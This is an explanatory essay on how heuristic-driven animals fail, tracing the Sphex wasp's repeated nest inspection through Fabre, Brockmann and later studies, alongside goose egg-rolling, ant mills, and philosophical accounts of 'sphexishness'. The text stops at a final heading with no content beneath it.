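# Sphexishness, ant mills and supernormal stimuli: how agents that run on heuristics fail

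## What are the three failures, and what is a heuristic agent?

Much animal behaviour looks purposeful. A wasp stocks a nest for young she will never meet, thousands of ants follow a trail, and a bird sits on her eggs until they hatch. Naturalists have also recorded cases in which such behaviour continues after it has stopped doing any good. Three of these cases have become stock examples in biology, cognitive science and philosophy. Writers use them to argue that a few simple rules can produce behaviour that looks purposeful as long as conditions stay normal.

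Digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* hunt crickets. The female paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, goes down to inspect the nest, then comes back up and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the nest again. In the usual telling, one wasp did this forty times in a row. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took the word *sphexishness* from this story to mean mechanical repetition by an agent that does not notice it is repeating itself. But the philosopher Fred Keijzer reviewed a century of experiments in *The Sphex story* (2013) and found that wasps often drop the extra inspection after a few trials and take the cricket in.

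Army ants are nearly blind and stay together by following the scent other ants leave on the ground. When a group gets separated from the main column, its leading ants can run into the group's own trail and follow it. The whole group then walks in a circle, which biologists call an ant mill. In the usual account, the ants keep walking until they die.

A bird that finds a giant model egg beside her own will try to retrieve the giant egg, or sit on it, and neglect the real one. Psych Web's *The Contributions of Konrad Lorenz*, a page for psychology students, describes a model the size of a football, which the bird never manages to bring in. Ethologists, biologists who study animal behaviour, call such an egg a supernormal stimulus, an artificial or exaggerated object that draws a stronger response than the natural one.

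### Rules that reach an end

A heuristic is a simple rule that ties an action to a cue and usually works in the conditions where it evolved or was learned. A traveller who picks the fullest restaurant in a strange town is using one. A heuristic agent acts on a collection of such rules instead of planning by search. An agent that plans by search predicts the outcomes of several actions, compares them with a goal, and takes the action whose outcome comes closest. A traveller does this when she reads four restaurants' menus, imagines a meal at each, and considers which she can afford.

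Her rule-following friend will eat just as well on most nights, and faster. But he will eat badly in a town where every tour bus stops at the same terrible place. Brittleness means performing well in usual conditions but failing sharply when they change. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first moved the wasp's cricket, had the idea in 1879. Keijzer reports his conclusion that instincts suit natural conditions perfectly but cannot cope with the artificial ones an experimenter sets up.

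An ape can plan by search too. In *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung*, the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz (1978) described a film of a young orang-utan in a room with a banana hanging out of reach and a box in a far corner. The ape looks from one to the other, has a fit of rage, turns its back and scratches itself all over. Then it looks again at the banana, at the floor directly under it, and at the box. It somersaults over to the box and within seconds has pushed it into place and taken the fruit. Lorenz called this thinking, by which he meant trial and error on an inner model of the room before the body moves. The film shows only where the ape looked, and the ape had learned in earlier trials that the objects in the room were useful. Still, an ape following a rule such as "see fruit, reach for fruit" would not have gone to the corner.

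A detour by itself is weaker evidence. In Lorenz's example, a carp sees a worm through a water plant too dense to swim through. The fish is attracted to the worm and avoids touching the plant, and these two tendencies together are enough to take it round the side, so it need not picture the route. Lorenz saw every gradation between the carp and the ape. The definitions above therefore separate two ways of choosing an action, and a single animal may use both.

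The carp gets its worm without planning, and instinct in general was supposed to work like that. *Hardwired Programs*, a University of Basel course text, quotes the psychologist William James, who in 1887 defined instinct as acting so as to produce certain ends "without foresight of the ends". Lorenz's account of nest-building, as described in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz* (Brigandt, 2004), removes most of the apparent paradox. The sight of nest material triggers the bird to grasp it with its beak. Having the material in its beak triggers the movement that works it into the nest. The bird is then ready to respond to the next twig. Enough repetitions produce a nest without the bird ever needing an idea of one.

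A heuristic agent can carry out steps in order without a plan, because each action leaves the world in the state that triggers the next. It can also correct errors if the cue lasts until the job is done. Suppose a goose retrieves any egg she sees outside her nest. Each time an egg slips away from her, she still sees it outside and tries again. She stops when no egg is left outside, without having to compare the result with a mental picture of a full nest.

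Such rules fit their ends because natural selection or learning has kept the ones whose cues went together with useful results in the places where the animals lived. The end helps explain why the bird has these rules, but the immediate cause of today's movement is a twig. Brigandt reports that Lorenz thought his opponents, who explained behaviour by the purposes it served, constantly confused these two kinds of cause. The weakness of such rules is that the cue still triggers the action when something breaks its connection to the useful result.

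### The goose and the egg

Ethologists call the cue in such a rule a sign stimulus, meaning the feature of an object or situation that sets off an instinctive response. Lorenz's colleague Niko Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that innate behaviour is always a response to only a few parts of a situation, even when the animal's senses take in the rest. A robin defending its territory attacks a bare tuft of red feathers but ignores a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will try to incubate objects of widely varying size and colour, provided they are rounded.

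The movement is a fixed action pattern, a stereotyped movement that, once triggered, tends to run to its end. Brigandt explains that Lorenz meant small movements that a camera can record, such as the motion of neck and beak with which a bird catches an insect. Longer behaviours combine several of these patterns, often with learned steps in between. Lorenz gave great weight to cases where the movement appears with nothing to act on. According to Psych Web, a squirrel that has lived in a metal cage from birth will scratch at the floor, make the movements of burying a nut without having one, and pat the metal where the nut would be.

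The greylag goose, the subject of Lorenz and Tinbergen's *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), is the textbook example of both terms. When a goose sees an egg outside her nest, she looks away, then looks back. She moves her head towards it in several short, quick movements, then walks up to it with her neck fully stretched and close to the ground. She sets the underside of her bill against the egg and slowly draws her neck in, rolling it towards the nest. The egg's shape makes it keep veering to one side or the other, and her bill moves from side to side to keep it on course. If the egg gets away from her, she goes back to the nest, sees it still lying outside and begins again.

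The goose makes two movements at once, pulling the egg towards the nest and correcting it sideways. Lorenz and Tinbergen separated them by changing what she had under her bill. In the best-known trial, the experimenter snatched the egg away after the pull had begun. The goose kept pulling all the way to the nest, where she feebly rolled the eggs already there. Lorenz wrote that the film of these runs without an egg showed no sideways corrections.

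The sideways bill movements were also missing when the goose retrieved a small cube, which rests steadily against the bill and does not veer. Roundness is therefore unlikely to be the only cue for egg-rolling, though this may not apply to incubation. When the experimenters laid a bundle of reeds at a slant to the goose's path, it forced the egg to one side. Her bill followed as she tried to overtake the egg and bring it back into line.

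The corrections therefore depend on feedback. When the goose feels the egg slip, it moves its bill to compensate. Lorenz called this kind of orienting response a *taxis*. He compared the whole arrangement to an ocean liner, whose navigator can set the rudder and order full or half speed but cannot change how the parts of the engine move together.

In this comparison, the engine is the pull, and by Lorenz's account neither its form nor its force changes at all once it has started. Part of his evidence is how the goose handles objects of the wrong weight or size. If the object is too light, she lifts it into the air. If it is even a little too heavy, she can't move it, and if it is too large, the movement jams. Her neck is strong enough to drag a tablecloth off a table with a full teapot on it, or to tear firmly rooted plants out of a lake bed. But when she rolls an egg, she uses only the force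 that suits a goose egg and can't increase it, and she doesn't work out that she could walk backwards with the object instead.

Textbooks tend to miss the distinction. A tutorial from the publisher Macmillan says the goose keeps moving its bill from side to side all the way to the nest even when the egg is gone, but Lorenz reported that the side-to-side movement stops without the egg. A Macmillan biology textbook says the response cannot be broken down into smaller units, although the purpose of the experiment was to break it down.

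It is less certain than Lorenz made it sound that the pull is a fixed programme. Mindreadings' *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration that draws on work by the psychologist Richard Marken, has the user hold a cursor on a target with a mouse, then suddenly disconnects the mouse from the cursor. For some time the user's hand goes on making the movements that would have kept the cursor in place, and so does a computer model that works purely by feedback. Perhaps, then, the goose is trying to keep the egg's pressure on her bill at a certain level, and her neck goes on moving because the pressure has vanished. If so, she should pull harder or faster after losing the egg, whereas a fixed programme should carry on as before. Lorenz's statement that the form never varies favours the programme, but careful measurements of the neck's speed with and without an egg would be better evidence than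 the fact that the neck keeps moving. On either account, the pull can continue without an egg, but the sideways corrections happen only when an egg slips.

The movement takes only a few seconds, but one part of it can deal with an experimenter's bundle of reeds while another fails with a little extra weight. The goose may therefore still be responding to what the egg is doing when the pull jams. The experiment may also explain why a bird might struggle in vain with a giant egg, because far more kinds of object can start the movement than it can bring back to the nest.

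Some of Lorenz's predecessors explained success and failure separately. As Lorenz recalled, the psychologist William McDougall credited insects with purposeful instinct when flying towards light was useful to them, and allowed a mechanical explanation only when they flew into a flame. The goose makes that division hard to keep up, because the same movement that fetches an egg continues after the egg is gone. But a wasp, a column of ants or a gull may do something absurd in circumstances that its ancestors seldom or never met, and we would need a further argument to conclude that its competence in ordinary conditions was only apparent.

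## Does a digger wasp repeat her nest inspection without end?

Fabre's wasp was the yellow-winged *Sphex*, a cricket hunter that nests in small colonies on sunny ground. Each female digs her own burrows, usually with three cells at the end of each, and puts an egg and three or four paralysed crickets in every cell. Fabre reckoned she has about thirty eggs to lay in September, which leaves her two or three days for each burrow. She brings a cricket home by one antenna, sets it down with its antennae touching the mouth of the hole, and runs down alone. A few seconds later her head comes up. The antennae are now within reach of her jaws, so she grips them and backs down the tunnel, pulling the cricket after her.

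Keijzer uses the name "cricket test" for Fabre's trick of moving the prey. After the wasp brings the cricket back to the entrance, she can either drag it straight in or go down alone first. If she goes down alone, that counts as one repeat, and the experimenter can move the cricket again.

### Forty repeats, or three

Fabre stopped after forty repeats because he lost patience, so nobody knows how long that wasp would have gone on. The other wasps he tested in her colony were just as persistent, though he gave no counts for them. A new generation nesting in the same place the following year behaved the same way.

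Fabre then tried a second colony some distance away. After he had moved the cricket two or three times, the wasp stood astride it, took it by the antennae and dragged it straight into the nest without inspecting first. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day he went to a third place, where the wasps repeated the inspection every time he moved the cricket.

Fabre decided that the stubborn wasps were the majority and the others a gifted minority. His evidence was only two stubborn colonies against one, and Keijzer points out that he never explained why he took the stubborn wasps for the normal case. The choice suited his wider view, because he rejected evolution and believed that God had created each species along with its behaviour. The popular version of the story, which the engineer Dean Wooldridge and the philosopher Daniel Dennett helped to spread, leaves out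 the second colony.

Fabre tried the test on two more species, both locust hunters. The white-edged *Sphex* kept going down alone, like the first colony. Panzer's *Tachytes*, which Keijzer's review does not cover, did the same. In *The Tachytes*, a chapter of a later book, Fabre wrote that she persisted however often he moved the locust, but he again gave no number. He likened her to the yellow-winged *Sphex*, as a creature that learns nothing and forgets nothing. He seems to have overlooked his second colony of that species, which did not keep going down alone.

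The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham admired Fabre's books but disagreed with them. They were Darwinists, and they were struck most by how much individual solitary wasps varied. Around 1900 they tested one female *Sphex ichneumonea*, the great golden digger, which hunts grasshoppers, by moving her prey while she inspected her nest. On the first day she went back down four times. The fifth time she found her grasshopper out of place, she seized it by the head and dragged it in backwards without stopping. The next day she carried it in after the Peckhams had moved it four times, and this time she went in head first. On the last day she repeated the inspection seven times before dragging it in.

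This wasp broke out of the repetition every time, and she used more than one movement to do it. Her longest run came last, so there is no sign that she learned from one day to the next, but three runs by one wasp are too few to settle that.

In the 1930s, Tinbergen's student Gerard Baerends and his future wife studied the question with better methods. They marked individual wasps of a small caterpillar-hunting species, then called *Ammophila campestris* and later *Ammophila adriaansei*. This wasp leaves her caterpillar beside the burrow, digs, and goes in head first. She backs out and turns round so that her abdomen is over the hole and her head faces the caterpillar. Then she grabs it and backs into the burrow.

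Baerends could get a digger wasp to repeat her nest inspection up to twenty times by moving the caterpillar. In the end the wasp skipped the digging and the inspection. She let go of the caterpillar just long enough to turn round, then took hold of it again and backed into the nest.

Baerends explained both the repetition and the escape by a hierarchy of internal states, each of which he called a *Stimmung*, German for "mood". An animal in a given state can perform only the actions that belong to it. Drawing in the caterpillar is a state low in the hierarchy with only a few movements, so the wasp has few alternatives when the usual order fails. This explains why she repeats the inspection many times but eventually stops. As Keijzer summarises it, though, the theory does not explain why the repetition lasts twenty trials rather than three.

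In 1959 Walter Teschner confirmed the maximum of twenty for Baerends's wasp, but he found that a related species, *Ammophila sabulosa*, repeated the inspection no more than three or four times before she stopped inspecting. In his single trial with a *Podalonia affinis*, the wasp repeated the inspection fifteen times. She then came up so fast that she had the caterpillar before he could move it, so the trial doesn't show whether she would have changed her routine.

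In 1979 Ribi and Ribi tested *Sphex cognatus* and reported that the wasp repeats her nest inspection "several times" before she grasps her prey and goes directly into the hole.

### Brockmann's thirty-one wasps

Most reports of these tests give the longest run, or a typical one, and leave out how many wasps did what. Jane Brockmann's 1985 study is the exception. She spent five years studying the great golden digger, the Peckhams' species, and Keijzer describes her procedure in some detail.

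Brockmann used sixteen positions around each nest entrance, at distances of 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres in four directions at right angles. One was the place where the wasp had left the prey. While the wasp was below, Brockmann moved the prey to one of the other fifteen positions, working through them in random order. Then Brockmann put it back where the wasp had first left it, and the wasp always drew it in from there.

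Of the 31 wasps, 12 completed the procedure, repeating the visit fifteen times. Another 10 broke the loop by drawing the prey in from one of the other positions. Five gave up searching for the missing prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann then retested 14 wasps. Four of them stayed in the loop and five broke out. Keijzer gives no result for the remaining five.

About two wasps in five behaved like the wasp in the story for as long as the test lasted, and about one in three did not, so neither response can fairly be called normal. Even after fifteen useless visits, a wasp finished the job at once when she came up and found her prey in the right place. The repetition continued only while somebody kept moving the prey.

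| Test | Wasp | Repeats | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* (yellow-winged), first colony | about 40 in one wasp | Fabre stopped |
| Fabre, 1879 | the same species, second colony | 2 or 3 in the first wasp | she dragged the cricket in |
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex albisecta* (white-edged) | no count | no change of routine |
| Fabre, later | Panzer's *Tachytes* | no count | no change of routine |
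| The Peckhams, about 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp on three days | 3 to 7 | she took the grasshopper in |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | up to 20 | she dropped the visit |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | up to 20 | she dropped the visit |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | 3 or 4 at most | she dropped the visit |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Podalonia affinis*, one trial | 15 | she beat Teschner to the prey |
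| Ribi and Ribi, 1979 | *Sphex cognatus* | "several" | she took the prey in |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | 15 in 12 of the wasps | Brockmann put the prey back |

This report uses Brockmann's figures to estimate roughly how likely Fabre's forty repeats were. Of the 22 wasps that either lasted all fifteen trials or drew the prey in, 12 lasted. If each wasp had the same chance *p* of drawing the prey in on every trial, the chance of lasting fifteen trials was (1 − *p*)¹⁵. Setting that equal to 12/22 gives a *p* of about 0.04. The chance of forty repeats in a row is then 0.96⁴⁰, or about one in five.

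On these assumptions, Fabre's famous wasp may have had a small chance of breaking out of the loop each time and simply not done so while he was watching. He also tested several wasps in that colony. If he had tried five such wasps, the odds would be about two in three that at least one of them would reach forty repeats. Counting Brockmann's five quitters as having left the loop raises the chance of leaving to about 5% a trial and lowers one wasp's chance of forty repeats to about one in nine, which is still not very unlikely.

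The weakest assumption here is that every wasp has the same chance of taking her prey in on every trial. The Peckhams' wasp, which belonged to Brockmann's species, took her prey in by the eighth trial at the latest on three separate days. If her chance were 4% on each trial, the probability of this happening on all three days would be only about one in fifty. Fabre's wasps, though of another species, also seem to have differed from colony to colony. And Brockmann kept changing the distance and direction of the prey, so wasps may have been more likely to take it in on some trials than on others.

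How the assumption fails matters a good deal. If some wasps change early and others never change, the 12 wasps that lasted fifteen trials would also have lasted forty, and more than half the cases would end in forty repeats. If instead every failed attempt makes a change more likely, because the wasp learns or tires of the routine, hardly any wasp would reach forty. The ceiling of twenty that Baerends and Teschner both found in *Ammophila adriaansei* looks more like this second pattern. Retests could help to separate the two, because wasps with lasting differences should behave the same way the second time. But we would need to know what each of Brockmann's 14 wasps did in its first test, and we can't tell this from the totals.

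### Why go down again?

Fabre couldn't see the point of the visit even when nobody interfered. The tunnel is wide enough for the wasp and her cricket together, and other hunting wasps carry their prey straight in. He guessed that the visit might have to do with parasites, then said he despaired of ever knowing. Later observers have suggested three uses for it, some of which would also apply to a repeat visit.

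The visit gives some wasps a place to turn round. Teschner noticed that some *Ammophila sabulosa* enter the burrow head first, turn inside, and come out head first to grab the caterpillar, while others back out and turn above ground. A wasp that turns inside arrives at the entrance facing the wrong way for dragging, so she can't skip the visit unless she learns to turn somewhere else.

Teschner complained that older reports, including Fabre's, don't make clear whether the wasps were using the visit to turn round, but some of the old descriptions are clearer than that. The Peckhams watched their wasp run down head first, turn round and come up before she pulled the grasshopper in. Fabre described Panzer's *Tachytes* going in and then putting out her head to seize the locust, so she too had probably turned inside. For wasps like these, the seemingly pointless visit is part of getting into position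 to pull in the prey.

The need to turn around inside the nest can't fully explain the repeated visits, though. Baerends's wasps turned above ground and still repeated the visit up to twenty times. Teschner made an even better comparison within a single species, *Ammophila sabulosa*. Females that needed the visit to turn around and females that didn't both repeated it three or four times at most.

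Brockmann instead thought the repeated repositioning and re-entering was "almost certainly" an adaptive response to prey that easily lodges in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards. A cricket's long, spiny hind legs trail behind it when the wasp pulls it in by the antennae, but the cricket might well jam if she pulled it in the other way. Fabre had seen something similar in a *Tachytes* that hunts mantises. She holds the mantis by its front end, so that its legs stretch back along the body. He thought she would have trouble getting them down a narrow tunnel if they stuck out sideways.

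This gives the wasp a good reason to bring the prey back to a particular spot and line it up, but it is less clear why she should then go down alone. Brockmann's own test could provide some evidence, since ten of her wasps pulled the prey in from a position they had not chosen. If the danger is that prey gets stuck, theirs should have got stuck more often than usual. Keijzer doesn't report whether it did.

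Parasites, unlike turning and lodging, would give the wasp a reason to look again even if she had looked a moment before. While she fetches her cricket, the nest is open and something may get in. Fabre once found a wasp of another species blocking up a burrow stocked with four crickets, while a *Sphex* that seemed to own the burrow chased her without effect.

But Fabre also saw a problem with the idea. The parasitic flies he watched around the burrows never went inside. They waited near the entrance to lay their eggs on the prey, so an extra inspection, which leaves the cricket unattended outside, increases the risk from these flies. Whether the extra inspection helps overall must depend on which parasites live in a given place and how much damage they do. Rosenheim and Sandri (2025) note that quantitative estimates of the impact of parasites exist for only a few species of *Ammophila*.

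Prey also goes missing naturally. Brockmann listed six natural reasons why a wasp might come up and not find it. Fabre saw paralysed crickets at the foot of banks, where they had rolled while the hunter was busy elsewhere. Caterpillars also slide down sandy slopes, so wasps that nest there naturally face something like the cricket test.

One of them, Teschner's wasp number 91, had her nest on a steep slope. Six times she brought the caterpillar up to the opening, let go of it to turn round, and failed to grab it before it slid away. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle instead of the front end. She dragged it up until it lay above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned. Then she grabbed it and pulled it in.

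Teschner took this as proof that at least some individuals can develop a new way of dealing with a problem. But this was one wasp, and he could not know whether she had used the same hold before. She might also have found it by chance after six failures. Still, the wasps that stop repeating the inspection in the cricket test mostly skip it and keep the rest of the routine, whereas number 91 changed her grip, where she put the caterpillar and how she used her legs, and all three changes helped with the same difficulty.

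### What the wasp remembers

Baerends, who recorded twenty repeats in one species, is better known for discovering that its females look after several nests at once and feed each larva in stages. A female first stocks a new burrow with one caterpillar, lays an egg and closes the entrance temporarily. After a day or more she returns without a caterpillar, opens the burrow and looks inside, then brings one or two caterpillars. Later she makes another visit empty-handed, brings three or more caterpillars, and closes the nest for good. In between, she works on her other burrows.

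Baerends and his future wife wanted to find out what the empty-handed visits were for, so they replaced the natural nest with a plaster one that let them count the caterpillars inside and change the number. The wasp adjusted her deliveries to the size of the larva and the amount of food she had found on her visit. A single visit influenced her deliveries for the rest of that day and even into the next. She could therefore remember the state of several nests while she was away hunting.

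Unlike the visit in the cricket test, these visits come at the start of a round of feeding, with no prey at the door. But they show that the wasp can take in information underground and use it many hours later.

Biologists have since renamed the species again, to *Ammophila pubescens*, and have recently returned to studying it. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered paralysed caterpillars to 277 females at their nest entrances on two heaths in Dorset. Just before an inspection, 22 of 25 wasps ignored the caterpillar or threw it aside, but just after an inspection, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it.

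Oi and colleagues conclude that the wasp's response depends on what she learned inside the nest. Offering her caterpillars doesn't quite prove this on its own, because a wasp with the rule "take a caterpillar if you have just been inside" would respond the same way without noticing anything about her larva. The digging wasps in the same study fit that sort of rule quite well. All of them refused a caterpillar when starting a new burrow, and 30 of 33 accepted one when the burrow was finished, though there was no larva to assess. The plaster nests are stronger evidence that the wasp uses information from her inspection, because her deliveries changed when the nest's contents changed.

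The Dorset team also measured gene activity in the wasps' brains. It differed between females caught inspecting and those caught digging, laying eggs or bringing food, and the genes more active in inspecting females included many linked to learning and memory. The comparison included only four inspecting wasps, so the finding is tentative but worth following up.

In a larger field study published in 2025, Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster followed wild *Ammophila* mothers whose nests were scattered among hundreds belonging to other wasps. According to the University of Cambridge, the wasps remember the locations of up to nine nests and feed their offspring in order of age, which lowers the risk that one of them starves. LBC reported that only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries, or about nineteen, went to another female's nest.

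The researchers also swapped caterpillars while the mothers were preparing their burrows. Mothers that ended up with a larger caterpillar waited longer before bringing that offspring more food, and used the time to start others. This is hard to explain by anything the wasp can see when she decides, because the caterpillar is underground in a closed nest. She might keep something as simple as a delay for each site, based on the size of the first delivery, without picturing the nest or planning a timetable. BBC News' *Scientists reveal 'remarkable' wasp memory* said that experts do not yet know how the wasps do it.

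The wasps' memory has limits. The University of Exeter reported that mothers made more mistakes when they had more offspring to look after, and when one offspring died and the feeding order changed.

Not all digger wasps may have the same ability. Rosenheim and colleagues (2025) point out that feeding the young over several visits is documented in only a handful of *Ammophila* species. More commonly, a mother brings all the food in one period of foraging, generally before the egg hatches, so she has no growing larva to check on and less to remember. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality*, a 2025 review, describes one non-social wasp whose mothers seemed to give each offspring a fixed quantity of food. They didn't appear to check how much was already there, and they didn't make up a shortage.

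Fabre had found something similar in the Languedocian *Sphex*, which puts one large insect in each burrow. He waited until a female was sealing her nest, pushed her aside, opened it, and took out the prey and the egg. She went in for a few moments, then came out and carefully sealed the empty burrow. Fabre left it alone for nearly a week, and she never came back to use it. Although she had been inside, the missing prey and egg apparently made no difference to what she did next.

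However, the cricket test is difficult to treat as a measure of memory, because the species Baerends studied can remember overnight what a larva needs and still go down the same hole twenty times in a row. This may be partly because the wasp checks only the nest when she goes down, and nothing is wrong there. The test keeps changing the position of the prey outside, which she can't learn about by inspecting the nest again.

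## How did the wasp come to stand for mindless behaviour?

Most philosophers who know about the wasp learned of it from a single paragraph by Dean Wooldridge, the engineer who helped make it famous. Naturalists had argued about the cricket test for decades before he wrote it. George Romanes reported Fabre's result in 1886 but left out the second colony, where the wasps had soon stopped inspecting their burrows. In 1900 Conwy Lloyd Morgan reported the Peckhams' contrary finding. Keijzer notes that psychology books of the late 1920s cited both sides and treated it as an open question whether insect behaviour was fixed.

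### One paragraph, copied and trimmed

In 1931 the novelist H. G. Wells, his son G. P. Wells and the biologist Julian Huxley told the story in *The Science of Life*, a popular survey of biology. They compared the wasp's actions to a set of cog-wheels, each starting the next with no variation. They too left out Fabre's second colony, but in the same paragraph they reported that the Peckhams had tried the experiment on an American *Sphex* that was "not quite so automatic" and eventually dragged its prey straight in.

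Wooldridge, who had co-founded an aerospace company before he wrote about the brain, told the story in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) without saying where he had found it. Keijzer traced it to *The Science of Life*, which Wooldridge lists in the references at the end of the chapter, and the two passages match closely. Wooldridge's version ends just before the point where the original mentions the Peckhams. He also left out Fabre's name, so readers who doubted the story had no name to look up.

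Some of Wooldridge's smaller changes also made the wasp look more mechanical. Wells and his co-authors wrote that she "never thought" of pulling the cricket straight in, which describes one insect in one experiment. Wooldridge changed this to "never thinks", which extends the remark to every wasp of the kind. He also dropped "apparently" from their statement that she goes inside to see that all is well, although Fabre himself had lost hope of knowing what the visit was for. The earlier authors called insect behaviour machine-like before describing the experiment, while Wooldridge let his readers admire the wasp's thoughtfulness before telling them about the cricket.

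He compared the wasp's routine to a computer program instead of cog-wheels. He wrote that a computer scientist would see the routine as a set of subroutines, stored instructions that run when certain conditions appear in the computer's input. He wanted to show that mechanical processes could produce intelligence, including human intelligence. Keijzer thinks this comparison spread the story to people in computing and control engineering, who knew little about insects and had no particular reason to check it.

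Daniel Dennett quoted the paragraph in 1973 as an example of explaining behaviour by its mechanism, without mentioning beliefs or desires. Hofstadter quoted it in his *Scientific American* column in 1982, and Dennett quoted it in full again in *Elbow Room* (1984). In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett was still using "sphexish" in passing to describe the fairly rigid routines of insects. When Keijzer searched the web in August 2009 for *Sphex* together with either Dennett or Hofstadter, he found 967 pages. Some academic writers had gone further than Wooldridge. One claimed that an experimenter could catch out all *Sphex* wasps, and another compared the wasp to a calculator adding ten and ten.

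The story was still circulating in 2013, when Keijzer published his review. That year Merow retold Wooldridge's version in a magazine essay, *Wasps on Autopilot*, and reported knowing of no evidence against Wooldridge's or Hofstadter's view of the wasp's mind. Merow was still uneasy, and asked how Wooldridge could be so sure of what a wasp never thinks.

### What the word means

Hofstadter wrote about the wasp in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), before he coined the word "sphexish". He allowed that its brain might contain rudimentary symbols that trigger one another. But he thought that, unlike people, it could not see several events as cases of the same thing without already having a concept for it, or ask what would happen if it did something else.

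Planning by search requires the second ability, but in the 1982 column Hofstadter emphasized the first. He suggested that people have something like a loop detector, which goes off when they get into a rut. It can detect kinds of rut they haven't met before, because it comes from a general ability to notice sameness where neither their genes nor their schooling prepared them to look.

Neither ability guarantees the other. A wasp with a built-in rule to skip the inspection after three visits would pass the cricket test without any sense of sameness, and a slightly different trick might still make her repeat herself. Someone who plans may try a key in a lock because she predicts that it will turn. If she kept no memory of her failures, she would make the same prediction each time and keep trying the key.

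The wasp's failure is closer to what Hofstadter meant by sphexishness than simple rigidity is. When she comes up from her burrow and finds her cricket gone, she searches for it and brings it back, but she supposedly doesn't notice that the same thing happened a minute ago.

In *Sphex*, where he coined the word "sphexishness", Hofstadter proposes that consciousness is the opposite quality, antisphexishness, "to the highest possible degree". That is hard to accept as it stands. People who can't stop washing their hands are often painfully conscious of repeating themselves, and a machine with a built-in counter could get out of a loop without, as far as we know, being conscious. Hofstadter also joked that perhaps the experimenter was the one in the rut.

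### When is a loop a mistake?

von Bülow (2004), in *Sphexishness and Capability*, tried to define the word so that it would fit people and wasps alike. Repetition isn't bad in itself. We breathe in and out all day and go to bed every night, and usually we shouldn't break either habit. So the definition has to pick out the loops that do harm and that the agent could in some sense escape.

It starts from a disposition, written S/B, which means that in situations of type S the agent does B. Three further conditions turn a disposition into sphexishness:

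1. There is something better to do, B⁺, which would generally serve the agent's interests more than B does in those situations and which would be easy for it in a technical sense.
2. There is a way of learning that would replace B with B⁺. The learning would be worth its costs and, again in the technical sense, easy after repeated failures.
3. In practice the agent is incapable of that learning, however often it fails.

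The proposal depends on the difference between technical and practical ability. An agent is practically capable of an action if it would perform it in at least some of a representative set of such situations. It is technically capable if it would perform the action when picturing the situation differently, and there are circumstances in which it would easily come to picture it that way. Von Bülow gives the example of Otto, who is in love with Anna but can't bring himself to phone her and say so. He knows how to use a telephone, and he would find it easy to call if he wrongly believed that Anna already loved him and was waiting to hear from him. He is therefore technically capable of calling, although in practice he fails every time.

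The wasp is likewise described as an automaton with three internal states. When she puts the cricket at the entrance, she switches to the first state and inspects the nest. When she comes back up, she switches to the second and pulls the cricket in if it is there. If it isn't, she switches to the third and searches for it. Once she has found the cricket and put it back at the entrance, she returns to the first state. Nothing in the sequence records that she has already inspected the nest. She too is technically capable of the better action, because she would drag the cricket in if she were in the second state when she put it down.

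But on this account the wasp has no way of learning to do it, so she fails the second condition and doesn't fully meet the definition of sphexishness, even though it is named after her. Von Bülow calls her sphexishness boring. The interesting kind is found in people, who have the means to learn but still don't.

Von Bülow took the description of the wasp's behaviour from Wooldridge and gave her species as *Sphex ichneumoneus*, the one the Peckhams tested. Their wasp dragged her prey in to her nest on all three days. If she did so because failures had changed her behaviour, she could learn, and was not sphexish in either sense. But she may instead have been lucky, and von Bülow counts an escape only if it comes from some kind of adaptation.

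The test for technical ability is very easy to pass. Von Bülow counts pain and cravings as ways of picturing a situation, and accepts that cutting off one's own finger is therefore technically easy for anybody with a good knife. Since so many actions pass, the distinction between people and wasps depends mainly on the condition about learning.

People who can learn sometimes fail to, partly because their beliefs affect what they experience. Someone with a phobia avoids the situations that would show her the danger is small. Beliefs also affect how people interpret events, so a man convinced that others dislike him for some flaw will take ordinary rudeness as a sign of that dislike. Resolving to change can become part of the loop too, as when someone repeatedly eats sweets, regrets it and resolves to stop, but leaves the sweets in the cupboard.

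### Can any agent notice all of its loops?

Hofstadter thought that people could keep breaking out of ruts forever, a process he called jootsing, from "jumping out of the system". He took the idea partly from the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, if a machine could list them, cannot prove some true statement. A mathematician can add that statement as a new axiom, but the larger system also has a true statement it cannot prove, so she can step outside that system too.

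In *The ‘No-Jootsing Theorem’ and the Nature of Consciousness*, Rickles quotes Hofstadter as concluding that no computer and no finite brain could contain the whole of this endless process. So the limit applies to people as well as machines. Any given brain will always have some further step that it hasn't taken and has no rule for taking.

Rickles argues for a stricter limit: a mind can never consider all of itself, because it has to separate the part that looks from the part it looks at. He calls this a theorem, but he derives it from a theory in which mind and matter are two aspects of something deeper, so a reader who rejects that theory needn't accept the proof.

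A simpler argument gives a limit without any theory of mind. An agent with ten bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. If its next state depends only on its present state and its surroundings, and the surroundings stay fixed, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps. From then on, everything it does repeats. It can't be counting the rounds, because a count would put it in a different state each time. It might register on every round that it is going in circles, but this can't lead it to do anything new, because each round is the same as the last.

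More memory only makes the longest possible loop longer. A chance event inside or outside the agent can end the loop, even if the agent notices nothing. Animals tire and age, and their surroundings change, so a real wasp is never in exactly the same state twice. The useful question, for wasps and for us, is which loops do enough harm to be worth watching for. Merow describes absent-mindedly pressing a soap dispenser a second time with a full dollop already in the other hand, the kind of loop that can go unnoticed for years and do no harm.

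### The fear of being a wasp

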